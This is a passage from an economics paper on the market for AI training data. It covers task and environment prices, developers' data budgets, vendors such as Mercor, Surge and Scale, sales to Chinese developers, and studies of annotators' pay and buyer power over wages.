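The billions in this estimate measure a liability that developers have avoided, not what they spend, which is why the paper's title includes the word "should." People wrote the text for other reasons, and developers mostly copied it from the web without paying. Developers would have to pay only if a court or legislature made them, and even then the bill could be very different. Someone who has already published a recipe might license it for much less than the cost of writing it again, because the same text can be licensed to many buyers, while a publisher of medical textbooks might hold out for more.

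Not having to pay for this writing currently helps newcomers compete, because they can download the same archive for free. They would lose that benefit if developers had to pay. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of writing each dataset with the annual revenue of ten organizations that train large models. The cost exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of them and 100% for three. They conclude that only the richest companies could still train leading models. How badly this hurt newcomers would depend on whether the rule also covered models that established firms had already trained.

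### Prices of tasks and environments

The data that frontier developers pay for increasingly takes the form of practice tasks. Several of the 18 people who gave Barber and Denain their views put the usual price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A founder of an environment company said that $20,000 for a task would be rare but possible, and that figure comes up for especially complex software engineering tasks. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers, which buy these tasks, confirmed the lower range, making it more credible than a seller's quote.

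Developers buy the simulated software separately. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Barber and Denain. One interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of the cheaper replicas, and it pays for each one once and reuses it for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, which is a very small amount for OpenAI.

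The founder of one environment company described deals of $1 million or more per quarter, and the researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

These prices allow a rough estimate of a newcomer's costs. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. Twenty ordinary websites and five complex products would add about $1.9 million. A startup that has raised a few hundred million dollars can afford this, though the top of the range would be a noticeable expense.

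DeepSeek extracted its tasks from GitHub, the main public host of software code, rather than buying them at those prices. Kourabi and Patel describe how another project, SWE-rebench, does this automatically. It starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program. The software then confirms that at least one test fails before the fix and that the tests pass afterwards, which leaves about 21,000 tasks. A newcomer can therefore get ordinary coding tasks for the cost of engineering and computing. There is no comparable public archive of office work, so a developer that wants its model to handle insurance claims or hospital records is more likely to have to buy tasks.

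Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI is building its own data team, to rely less on vendors and avoid paying their margins. One founder Barber and Denain interviewed had seen substantially more of this recently. A company with steady demand for thousands of tasks can keep such a team busy, but one that needs a few hundred a year probably can't and has to keep paying the vendors' margins.

### A task's price and the computing it uses

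Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that buying cheap tasks may cost developers more than it saves. They work at Mechanize, a startup that builds and sells RL tasks, so they have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but their reasoning is explicit enough to check.

They start with how much a model writes while attempting one task. In August 2025, when they published the argument, they put this at about 100,000 tokens for the hardest training tasks. At a growth rate of five times a year, it would reach 500,000 within a year. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model. They assume 64 attempts per task, the number DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The computing for one task in one training run is then

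500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

A developer uses the same task in several runs, some experimental and some final. If it uses a task five times, the computing costs $2,400 in total. At the shorter lengths of August 2025, the total would have been $480, so Erdil and colleagues thought that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already wasteful. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models within about a year.

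The link between the two costs is that data and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A badly written task wastes all the computing that a developer spends on it. One simple way to express this is to let the benefit from a task be proportional to d^a × c^b, where d is the money spent on building the task, c is the money spent on computing, and the exponents a and b describe how much each contributes. For a fixed total budget, the benefit is greatest when

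d/c = a/b

If computing per task rises fivefold, spending on the task should too. This supports the prediction that the two will grow together, but not the idea that they should be about equal. If the exponent a is a quarter of the exponent b, then $2,400 of computing justifies a $600 task. Erdil and colleagues measure neither exponent, so the argument doesn't establish whether the right price is $600 or $2,400.

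The $2,400 is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price of tokens because a developer could have sold that computing to customers instead. That is reasonable when customers are waiting for capacity, but otherwise the cost of running the model is a better guide. Epoch AI considers a 50% margin plausible for OpenAI's sales in 2024, which would reduce the $2,400 to $1,200. The number of attempts matters more, since eight attempts instead of 64 would cut every figure in the calculation to an eighth.

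The prices that Barber and Denain heard in early 2026 ranged from $200 to $2,000, and only the top of that range approaches the "few thousand dollars" that Erdil and colleagues forecast. This early evidence suggests the forecast was too high, but it is not conclusive. Erdil and colleagues gave developers until about August 2026 and were forecasting prices for flagship models, while Barber and Denain's range covers buyers of all sizes.

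The calculation implies that a larger developer can get more training out of a task for the same price, though Erdil and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. A developer that uses a $1,000 task in five runs pays $200 per use. A smaller developer that can afford only one run pays the full $1,000 for one use, about twice the task's $480 computing cost.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI planned to spend

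The most quoted figure for a single developer's budget comes from The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*, a September 2025 article about training models on office software. Barber and Denain cite it as reporting that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, relays the figure as a rumor of up to $1 billion. Both versions describe spending that Anthropic discussed, not confirmed spending.

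The $1 billion figure also looks high compared with the size of contracts. At $10 million per vendor per quarter, Anthropic would have needed 25 vendors to spend that much in a year. Kourabi and Patel believed it was working with more than a dozen. Some contracts may have been much larger, or the figure may have included Anthropic's own staff and the cost of running the environments.

A budget of $1 billion was more than a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue in 2025, when the company discussed spending that much, but 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $4.6 billion for the whole year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It reached $16.286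 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A $1 billion budget would still be a very heavy cost for a newcomer with Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

EconoTimes takes its figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. EconoTimes reports $8.945 billion of computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for data. A $1 billion annual data budget would come to $500 million over six months, less than 6% of that expense. Companies can include payments to data vendors in a broader category such as research and development, so even audited accounts may not show them separately.

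Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026, about $19 billion, which makes data spending about 5% of computing spending. They acknowledge that the two figures are for different companies. The projection is also out of date. It matches OpenAI's forecast from the third quarter of 2025, which The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* describes. In a later forecast, also reported by The Decoder, OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The $1 billion is about 3% of the $32 billion.

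OpenAI's forecasts of its data costs seem to contradict each other. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts them at $500 million for "this year", falling to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. ForkLog reports about $1 billion for experts and RL environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

Most of the difference between these figures comes from their dates. PC Gamer presents its forecast as new, but the forecast almost certainly dates from 2024, so "this year" means 2024. It puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at an estimated $4 billion, which is close to the company's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion and far below its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot. ForkLog's figures date from September 2025, when *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reported that the company had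 raised its overall spending plans.

Between the two forecasts, OpenAI had begun training models to reason by reinforcement learning on graded tasks, which created demand for data that it had not anticipated in the earlier forecast. The categories may also differ, since "acquiring training data" could include licenses from publishers, while the later figure covers experts and environments. But a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain an increase from $200 million to $8 billion, or about 40-fold, for the end of the decade. OpenAI changed its mind about how much human expertise it would need. Such a large revision is a reason to be less confident in the $8 billion forecast too.

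Once their dates are clear, OpenAI's data and computing figures can be compared fairly well. The last row of the table divides the 2030 data forecast by the average training cost for 2028 to 2030, which follows from The Decoder's report that training would cost nearly $440 billion in total through 2030.

| Year | OpenAI's data spending | Computing for research and training | Data as a share of computing |
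|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.5 billion, forecast | $5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate | 10% |
| 2025 | $1 billion, planned | Over $9 billion, forecast | Up to 11% |
| 2030 | $8 billion, forecast | Over $110 billion a year, forecast | About 7% |

On these figures, the data bill grows 16-fold in six years, and computing costs grow slightly faster. This resembles a market where computing costs limit the number of frontier developers, and where free data would not make room for more. A newcomer that cannot raise $1 billion for data is even less likely to raise $9 billion for computing. The planned $1 billion is 3% of OpenAI's total spending in 2025, which TechCentral.ie puts at $34 billion.

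Estimates of industry-wide spending suggest that the developers' own figures may be too low. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports that no good statistics exist, but that investors and insiders roughly estimate that the industry spends over $10 billion a year on data, nearly all of it by about five companies. That would average roughly $2 billion each, yet OpenAI had planned to spend $1 billion, and Kourabi and Patel believe that it spends more on data than Anthropic and many other developers.

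OpenAI may have spent well over its plan, or the insiders may have counted licenses and in-house staff, or they may have overestimated. If the $10 billion figure is right and OpenAI's share was $2 billion, data made up about 22% of its forecast training costs for 2025. That is twice the share in the table but still well below the cost of computing.

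## Market records on data vendors and their customers

Most of the money developers spend on outside data goes to private companies that publish no accounts. Public information about these vendors comes from documents they prepared for investors, interviews with their founders, and leaks. These sources are enough to estimate the size of the largest vendors and to name many of their customers. They also offer some evidence on whether a large developer can shut out rivals by buying exclusive rights to data or by buying the vendor.

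### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's three founders began in 2023 by placing Indian engineers with American startups. Their first customer paid $500 a week, according to 周's *揭秘Mercor* (2026), a Chinese-language profile. Mercor then recruited over a thousand engineers who worked for frontier developers through Scale AI, an older data vendor. When some of them complained about late or missing pay and about Scale's platform, Mercor began selling to developers directly.

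Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models, according to financial documents obtained by The Information. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two much younger developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, so newcomers can buy from the same vendor as the leaders, at least if they are well funded.

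The Information wrote that the half-year figure was 70% higher than revenue for all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million and an annualized pace 3.4 times that. A Chinese summary, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), changed this to 70% growth over a year. The summary also relays that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

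Another common figure, annual revenue of $2 billion, is weakly supported because it is a projection from June alone. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) traces it to a post by Brendan Foody, one of Mercor's chief executives. The projection implies June revenue of about $167 million, which leaves an average of $89 million for each of the previous five months. Mercor's disclosure in May that it paid contractors over $14 million a week fits the lower figure, since two-thirds of $89 million a month is just under $14 million a week.

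In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced on November 10 a $750 million funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Some of the money bought shares from employees, and Riley notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much. Investors had seen a forecast of nearly $69 billion in revenue for 2030, with less than a third from model developers. Even if developers supplied only a quarter of the total, they would pay Mercor $17 billion, about twice what OpenAI expected to spend on experts and environments that year. The forecast is better evidence of what Mercor wanted investors to believe than of what developers will spend.

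Mercor pays its contractors about $670 of every $1,000 in revenue, which suggests that it has less power over OpenAI and Anthropic than 周 claims. 周 argues that the two companies depend heavily on Mercor because exclusive data now determines which model wins. If developers had no alternative, though, Mercor could charge them far more than it pays its contractors. Mercor expects its margin to reach 56% by 2030, which could reflect more power over customers or a shift from labor to software.

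Documents written for investors don't have to meet the standards of audited accounts. The published figures also omit the details that matter most for competition: how the 91% divides among customers, how much of it pays for exclusive use, and whether Reflection AI pays the same price per task as OpenAI.

### Surge, Scale and the smaller vendors

Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 with "a couple million" dollars of his savings, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. By 2024, it had revenue of about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes interview with Chen cited in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), which also reports his statement that the company was profitable almost from its first day. Surge's margin is unknown. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Surge keeps $200 of a $1,000 contract.

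The table lists the figures reported in the press. They come from different years, and a valuation reflects investors' expectations for a company as well as its current sales.

| Vendor | Sales | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge | About $1.2 billion, 2024 | $15 billion, sought in 2025 |
| Scale | $870 million, 2024; another estimate exceeds $1.4 billion | Over $29 billion, June 2025 |
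| AfterQuery | At least $50 million a year from Chinese customers alone | $3.2 billion, September 2026 |
| UniPat | No public figure | $2.5 billion, in talks, September 2026 |

Other vendors have different origins. Handshake started as a job network for students and now employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Micro1 started in recruiting, like Mercor, and Snorkel grew out of Stanford research on software that labels data automatically. UniPat, a Chinese company whose founder previously worked on post-training at Alibaba, makes tests and machine-generated training data. It was less than a year old when news of its funding talks leaked.

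This market may have been highly concentrated in 2024. If total sales were $2.5 billion, the top of the range estimated earlier, Surge had 48% and Scale 35%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 3,500, nearly twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But if smaller vendors sold a combined $2 billion, the two leaders would contribute only about 1,300 to the index. In either case, Mercor was still able to grow from negligible sales to a size comparable to the two leaders in about two years.

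### One exclusive buyer or several ordinary ones

Barber and Denain heard that exclusive use of a task sells for four to five times the ordinary price. A vendor that ordinarily charges $1,000 could therefore charge one exclusive buyer about $4,500. The cost of building the task is the same either way, so it does not affect the choice between selling exclusively and selling to several customers. If extra copies cost nothing to deliver, selling to several customers brings in more once the vendor expects five at the ordinary price.

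Serving each customer does cost something, because the vendor has to negotiate a contract, install the environment and fix faults. If p is the ordinary price, k the exclusive price as a multiple of p, and m the cost of serving one customer, the vendor is indifferent when the number of ordinary customers is

n = (kp − m)/(p − m)

With m at $200, this gives 4,300/800, or about 5.4, so the vendor needs six customers before it prefers to share. If each developer has an even chance of buying, the vendor must approach at least 11 to expect more from sharing, and a cautious vendor might still take the certain $4,500.

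A vendor that sells a task exclusively gives up its other sales, so it should charge roughly what those sales would have brought in. An exclusive price four or five times the shared price therefore suggests that vendors expect to sell a typical shared task to about four or five developers. That fits the estimate in *Feeding the machine* that about five companies do nearly all the spending. If ten developers wanted the same task, an exclusive sale would have to bring in about $10,000 to be worthwhile. New developers that want the same tasks as the leaders therefore raise the price the leaders must pay for exclusive data.

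A small developer benefits from this only when it needs what many others need, such as ordinary coding or spreadsheet tasks. When vendors sell the hardest tasks on exclusive terms, it loses little at first, since its model may be too weak to learn from them. It faces the higher price once it approaches the frontier.

Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人 that a developer and a vendor design some datasets together for that developer alone, while other datasets go to several customers, who share the cost of experts and checking. If an exclusive dataset targets one model's mistakes, it would be of limited use to other developers, so exclusivity takes less away from them.

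### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal is a rough natural experiment because it suddenly gave Meta a large interest in a vendor that its rivals depended on. If access to Scale were scarce, those rivals should have struggled to replace it.

Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. The concern was that Meta might learn through Scale what its competitors were doing. A request for 5,000 tasks on reading contracts, for example, can show a vendor where a model is weak and what its developer plans to sell. Google was therefore giving up a supplier by choice, not being cut off by Meta.

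Other vendors gained after the deal. Within two weeks, TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025) reported that Scale's troubles were adding to Mercor's momentum. But Mercor had already grown 45% a month for a year, and Surge had overtaken Scale by most estimates before the deal. Scale had also missed its revenue and profit targets for the previous year, according to Palazzolo. The deal sped up a change that had already begun, but the size of that effect can't be measured without a comparison group.

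The episode is still fairly strong evidence that owning one vendor does not shut rivals out. The vendor's main assets were annotators, who can sign up with a competitor, and methods that several competitors also knew. Developers kept releasing better models after the split. The evidence is weaker for small developers, which have less bargaining power than Google when a vendor is short of capacity. They might also have waited longer for data if Google's orders had filled the remaining vendors' schedules, but no public record tracks waiting times.

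Merger control had only limited tools for this deal. Meta was Scale's customer and did not sell annotation itself, so the purchase did not change the vendor market's concentration index. US law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares, but not non-voting shares. The authorities can still investigate exempt deals, and their 2023 guidelines specifically cover minority stakes, as well as deals that let a company restrict a product its rivals need or see rivals' confidential information.

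An authority could have sought a firewall between Meta and Scale, with outside monitoring. This might have reassured some customers, but it could not have made Google trust the arrangement. Blocking the investment would have required evidence that it would harm competition, and Google's ability to move its orders elsewhere would have weakened that case. Merger law also doesn't usually prevent a company from hiring another's chief executive, although Wang's move may have worried customers as much as the investment did.

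UniPat's funding talks raise a similar problem. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned to lead the round and Tencent planned to join it. Both companies develop models and buy data, so other Chinese developers might hesitate to order from UniPat. Nvidia, which 周 describes as an important customer of Mercor, also joined Mercor's November round, but as one of more than a dozen investors.

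### New vendors and new customers

Vendors need little capital to start, because they can pay contractors out of customers' payments. Chen's savings and Mercor's $500-a-week customer are evidence of this, and investors have since made entry even easier. 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Bespoke Labs, which sells training data and environments, had raised $40 million by July. Each new vendor gives developers, including those too small to interest Surge or Mercor, another seller to bargain with.

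Established vendors are trying to gain an advantage over rivals through acquisitions and hiring. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) points out a possible conflict of interest, since Foody had personally invested in Deeptune. Mercor has also offered rivals' employees signing bonuses of up to $2 million, according to Forbes. Bonuses that large suggest fierce competition among vendors, but a startup with a few million dollars can't match them.

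The crowded data market also has many bad sellers, which favors developers that can test what they buy. Z Finance describes a 5 million yuan order in China that passed through so many subcontractors that annotators received only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. In such cases, a vendor may prepare the first 5% of the data carefully and fill the rest of the order with poor data. Large buyers now train models with and without each vendor's data and blacklist vendors whose data does not help. A small developer that cannot afford such tests has to rely on a vendor's reputation, and reputable vendors can charge more.

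Mercor also wants to sell to companies that don't develop general-purpose models. Such companies brought in about 9% of its revenue, or $55 million, in the first half of 2026. Mercor offers to train an open-weight model further on a customer's own work. In one demonstration, specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor ran the test itself and had an interest in a good result. At the usual prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million, which a mid-sized company could easily afford.

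Such customers should make sharing more profitable, since a bank and a new developer may want the same accounting tasks. These customers also make vendors less dependent on the few developers that currently provide most of their revenue. Palazzolo notes that those developers sometimes cut their spending, which has led vendors to seek business in consulting and abroad. Appen, one of the oldest vendors, turned to Chinese model builders.

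### Sales to Chinese developers

Chinese developers often trail the leaders in capability, so their purchases help show whether vendors also serve companies that are behind. A ChinaTalk investigation in November 2026 linked nine US vendors to work for Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes. The data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes also reports that SemiAnalysis believes environments from Surge played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If so, shared data helped two developers close part of the gap. However, neither model had a version trained without the environments for comparison.

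The most quoted estimate of this trade, from a Forbes report of August 5, is that China's six largest developers spend $500 million a year on US data vendors. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the figure from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who passed on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. By the end of the month, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) had cited the figure in the New York Post without describing these sources.

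The $500 million estimate looks high compared with other figures. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, at most $12 million, from Chinese developers. At that rate, Mercor and AfterQuery together account for roughly $100 million a year at most, unless AfterQuery's sales are well above the $50 million minimum. Z Finance puts China's entire core budget for advanced data at one to two billion yuan, or no more than about $300 million. Both estimates could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labeling, but neither has a documented calculation.

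Two people told Osawa that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). The founders of Micro1 and Scale have publicly attacked Mercor's sales to China, accusing it of helping Chinese companies copy models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, Куликова reported on December 4, citing Forbes (*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Foody denied the accusation and said Chinese customers account for less than 1% of revenue.

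Mercor's critics compete with it for customers, which is a reason for caution about their motives, but their accusation could still be true even if Foody's percentage is correct. One percent of $2 billion is $20 million, enough for 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or about 40% of the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. Sales that are minor for Mercor can therefore be important to the buyer. Whether they amount to copying depends on whether Mercor resells work it did for American developers or produces new tasks with the same experts, which the revenue figures don't show.

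Some American politicians want to restrict the trade. Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that vendors should not hold US government contracts while helping companies the Pentagon has linked to China's military. A year earlier, Hovde (2025) had proposed in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that the US export-control agency monitor vendors' foreign investors and customers. Restrictions might protect American developers' lead, but they would also leave fewer buyers for shared tasks, giving vendors more reason to sell exclusively. Companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, as Mercor did with Qwen, could have weaker models to start from.

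### In-house teams and the Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor's data through an outside supplier's software. The breach exposed about four terabytes of data and led to class-action lawsuits, according to 硅星人. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Mercor still took in more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so orders from other customers more than made up for those it lost from Meta.

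The breach showed that when several competing developers use the same vendor, a single attack can reveal the plans of all of them. Developers told Barber and Denain that they do data work themselves partly to keep such plans secret, and partly because their own staff may know the subject best, particularly when the tasks involve AI research.

In China, AI companies have bought more outside data as their internal data teams have grown. ByteDance used to rely on its apps and its own annotators, but in August 2026 it created a company-level department to find, buy and check data, according to Z Finance. The next month, Tencent put its chief AI scientist in charge of its data department. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance also recruit professionals directly through their own platforms, paying 100 to 500 yuan ($15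 to $75) per task. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, buys little from vendors. These companies still need outside experts, but the largest can recruit many of them directly, without paying a vendor's margin.

At Mercor's margin of 33%, a developer that spends $100 million a year with vendors could save at most $33 million by producing the data itself, before paying for recruiters, software and checking. A developer that spends $1 million could save at most $330,000, enough to pay perhaps one or two engineers in San Francisco. A smaller company can still produce data cheaply in-house if its product already generates the material, as Cursor does when it builds training tasks from the work of programmers who use its code editor.

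## Labor-market studies of annotation work

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the price of its data depends mostly on what people will accept for the work. A developer that could pay less than its rivals for the same work would have a cost advantage. Economists have found that buyers of routine online tasks had great power over pay, but both small and large buyers had it. Evidence on experts' pay is thinner and suggests that buyers have less power over it.

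### General labeling and expert judgment

General annotators label images, transcribe speech or compare short answers, and need little training. Experts write and grade problems in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Demand quickly moved toward experts. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, quotes a startup founder who went from "middle-school-level data" to expert data in about two years.

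Pay now varies widely. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham 2026) gives figures from Deel, an international payroll company. In 2025, 30.3% of the AI trainers in Deel's data earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19.1% earned $50 to $75, and 6.1% earned $100 or more. If everyone worked the same hours, the quarter of trainers in the two higher bands would cost more than three times as much as the 30% earning $15 to $20. Experts' pay therefore probably accounts for much more of developers' costs than general annotators' pay does.

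Advertised rates are higher. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 rates. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave $60 for coding. The site earns referral fees from some of its listings, and its median doesn't account for how much work follows each advertisement. It gives equal weight to a $150 post for a surgeon that may lead to two hours of work and a $15 post for image labeling that may lead to thousands.

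Deel's *State of Global Hiring Report* covers about 70,000 trainers, of whom 58% live in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines, 2.1% in Canada and 1.7% (about 1,200 people) in Kenya. These shares understate the work done in poorer countries, because the report covers only contracts that run through Deel's own platform and probably misses most people employed by local outsourcing companies. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, for example, says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes a workforce concentrated in countries with high youth unemployment and weak labor regulation.

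### Pay after unpaid time

An annotator's hourly pay can be much lower than task prices suggest. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured hourly earnings on Amazon's online marketplace where customers post small tasks at a fixed price. A browser extension recorded when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

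Unpaid work explains part of this. Workers returned 12.8% of tasks unfinished and without pay, and those tasks took up 32% of the recorded working time. The extension did not record why workers gave up, but unclear instructions and broken pages are likely reasons. Workers lost much less time to rejections of finished work, as customers rejected only 0.6% of the tasks with a known outcome.

Pay also varied by task. Transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while evaluating videos, which is closer to judging a model's answers, paid $10.30. The average customer paid $11.58 an hour, but a small number of customers posted huge batches at low rates. This could mean large buyers had more power over pay, but much of the volume was simple transcription, which might have paid poorly regardless of the buyer. The data covered only workers who chose to install the extension, and Hara and colleagues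 note that the most experienced workers may have seen no need for it.

Data workers for today's AI companies still face low pay and unpaid waiting. The Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for waiting. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

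The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. However, the respondents' median wage matches the bottom of the lowest band that Deel reports.

WageIndicator's survey in Kenya had only 57 responses, collected while more than 1,000 workers were losing their jobs because Meta had ended a contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company. Respondents had earned about $200 in the previous month from their main employer or platform. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But none of the women and only two in ten men earned enough to cover living expenses and the costs of working from home, such as internet and power.

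Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, audited 16 platforms for online work, including freelance and translation sites as well as annotation companies. It checked their terms, asked managers for evidence and used survey responses from 776 workers in 100 countries. Only four platforms provided evidence that most of their workers earned even the local minimum wage. Mechanical Turk scored zero out of ten overall, and Remotasks, which belongs to Scale, scored two. Fairwork gives points only for clear evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a platform underpays.

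### Measuring buyers' power over pay

Economists measure a buyer's power over wages by how many workers it loses when it pays less. Low wages alone do not prove this power, since the work may be worth little. The labor-supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when one buyer raises its pay by 1%. If workers can easily find equally good work elsewhere, η is very high, because nearly all of them would leave after a small pay cut.

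Suppose an hour of labeling is worth p to the buyer, and the buyer sets the wage w that leaves it with the most profit. A higher wage attracts more workers but leaves less profit on each. The best wage for the buyer is

w = p × η/(1 + η)

If the hour is worth $20 and η is 4, the buyer pays $16. If η is 0.1, it pays $1.82.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated η on Mechanical Turk in two ways. They first used software that recorded when batches of tasks appeared and disappeared. If pay attracts workers, better-paid batches should disappear sooner. In the raw data, they took longer, probably because better-paid tasks also tend to be harder. So the researchers trained a program to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description, size, time limit and other features. Across about 645,000 batches, those that paid 10% more than predicted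 disappeared only about 0.8% sooner than predicted, which implies an elasticity of 0.08.

They also reanalyzed five earlier experiments, three of which team members had helped run, that had offered workers random amounts. In one, 1,800 people saw the same task, judging whether a product review was positive, at 3, 4 or 5 cents. At 3 cents, 357 of 600 accepted, and at 5 cents, 371 of 600 did, so raising pay by two-thirds attracted 4% more workers. The average elasticity across the five experiments, weighted toward the more precise ones, was 0.14.

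Dube and colleagues calculate that workers received less than 20% of the value of what they produced, assuming that buyers made full use of their power. This calculation uses a version of the formula that also covers keeping workers who have already started. The experiments are convincing on whether people accept a particular small task because the pay offers were random, and the result is stronger because it agrees with the much larger set of recorded tasks.

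An elasticity of 0.1 can't describe how a data vendor recruits over a year, though. At that value, a vendor would have to raise pay about a thousandfold to double its workforce through pay alone (2 to the power of 1/0.1 is 1,024). Mercor and Surge grew much more than that without any such increase, by finding people who had not done the work before. The estimate may also be low because of the method used. In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, Sokolova and Sorensen (2020) collected 1,320 elasticities from 53 studies and found that direct estimates of how workers respond to pay, like those by Dube and colleagues, tend to be lower than estimates derived from how pay varies with the number of workers.

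### When buyer power helps large developers

The buyers in the experiments were researchers, some of whom needed only a few hundred people, yet they faced the same weak response to pay as other buyers. Dube and colleagues doubt that a shortage of buyers explains this. They point to workers' different tastes for tasks and the difficulty of comparing tasks, since the site did not let workers sort them by hourly pay. A startup and a large technology company could both take advantage of that difficulty, so this kind of buyer power lowers costs for all buyers and does not contribute to concentration.

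Buyer power raises concentration only if large developers can pay less than small ones for the same work. Suppose a large developer could get annotators for 20% less than anyone else. With wages at two-thirds of a vendor's price, its data would cost about 13% less. OpenAI would then save $133 million on the $1 billion that it planned to spend on data in 2025. That would be a real advantage, but it equals only about 1.5% of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and training.

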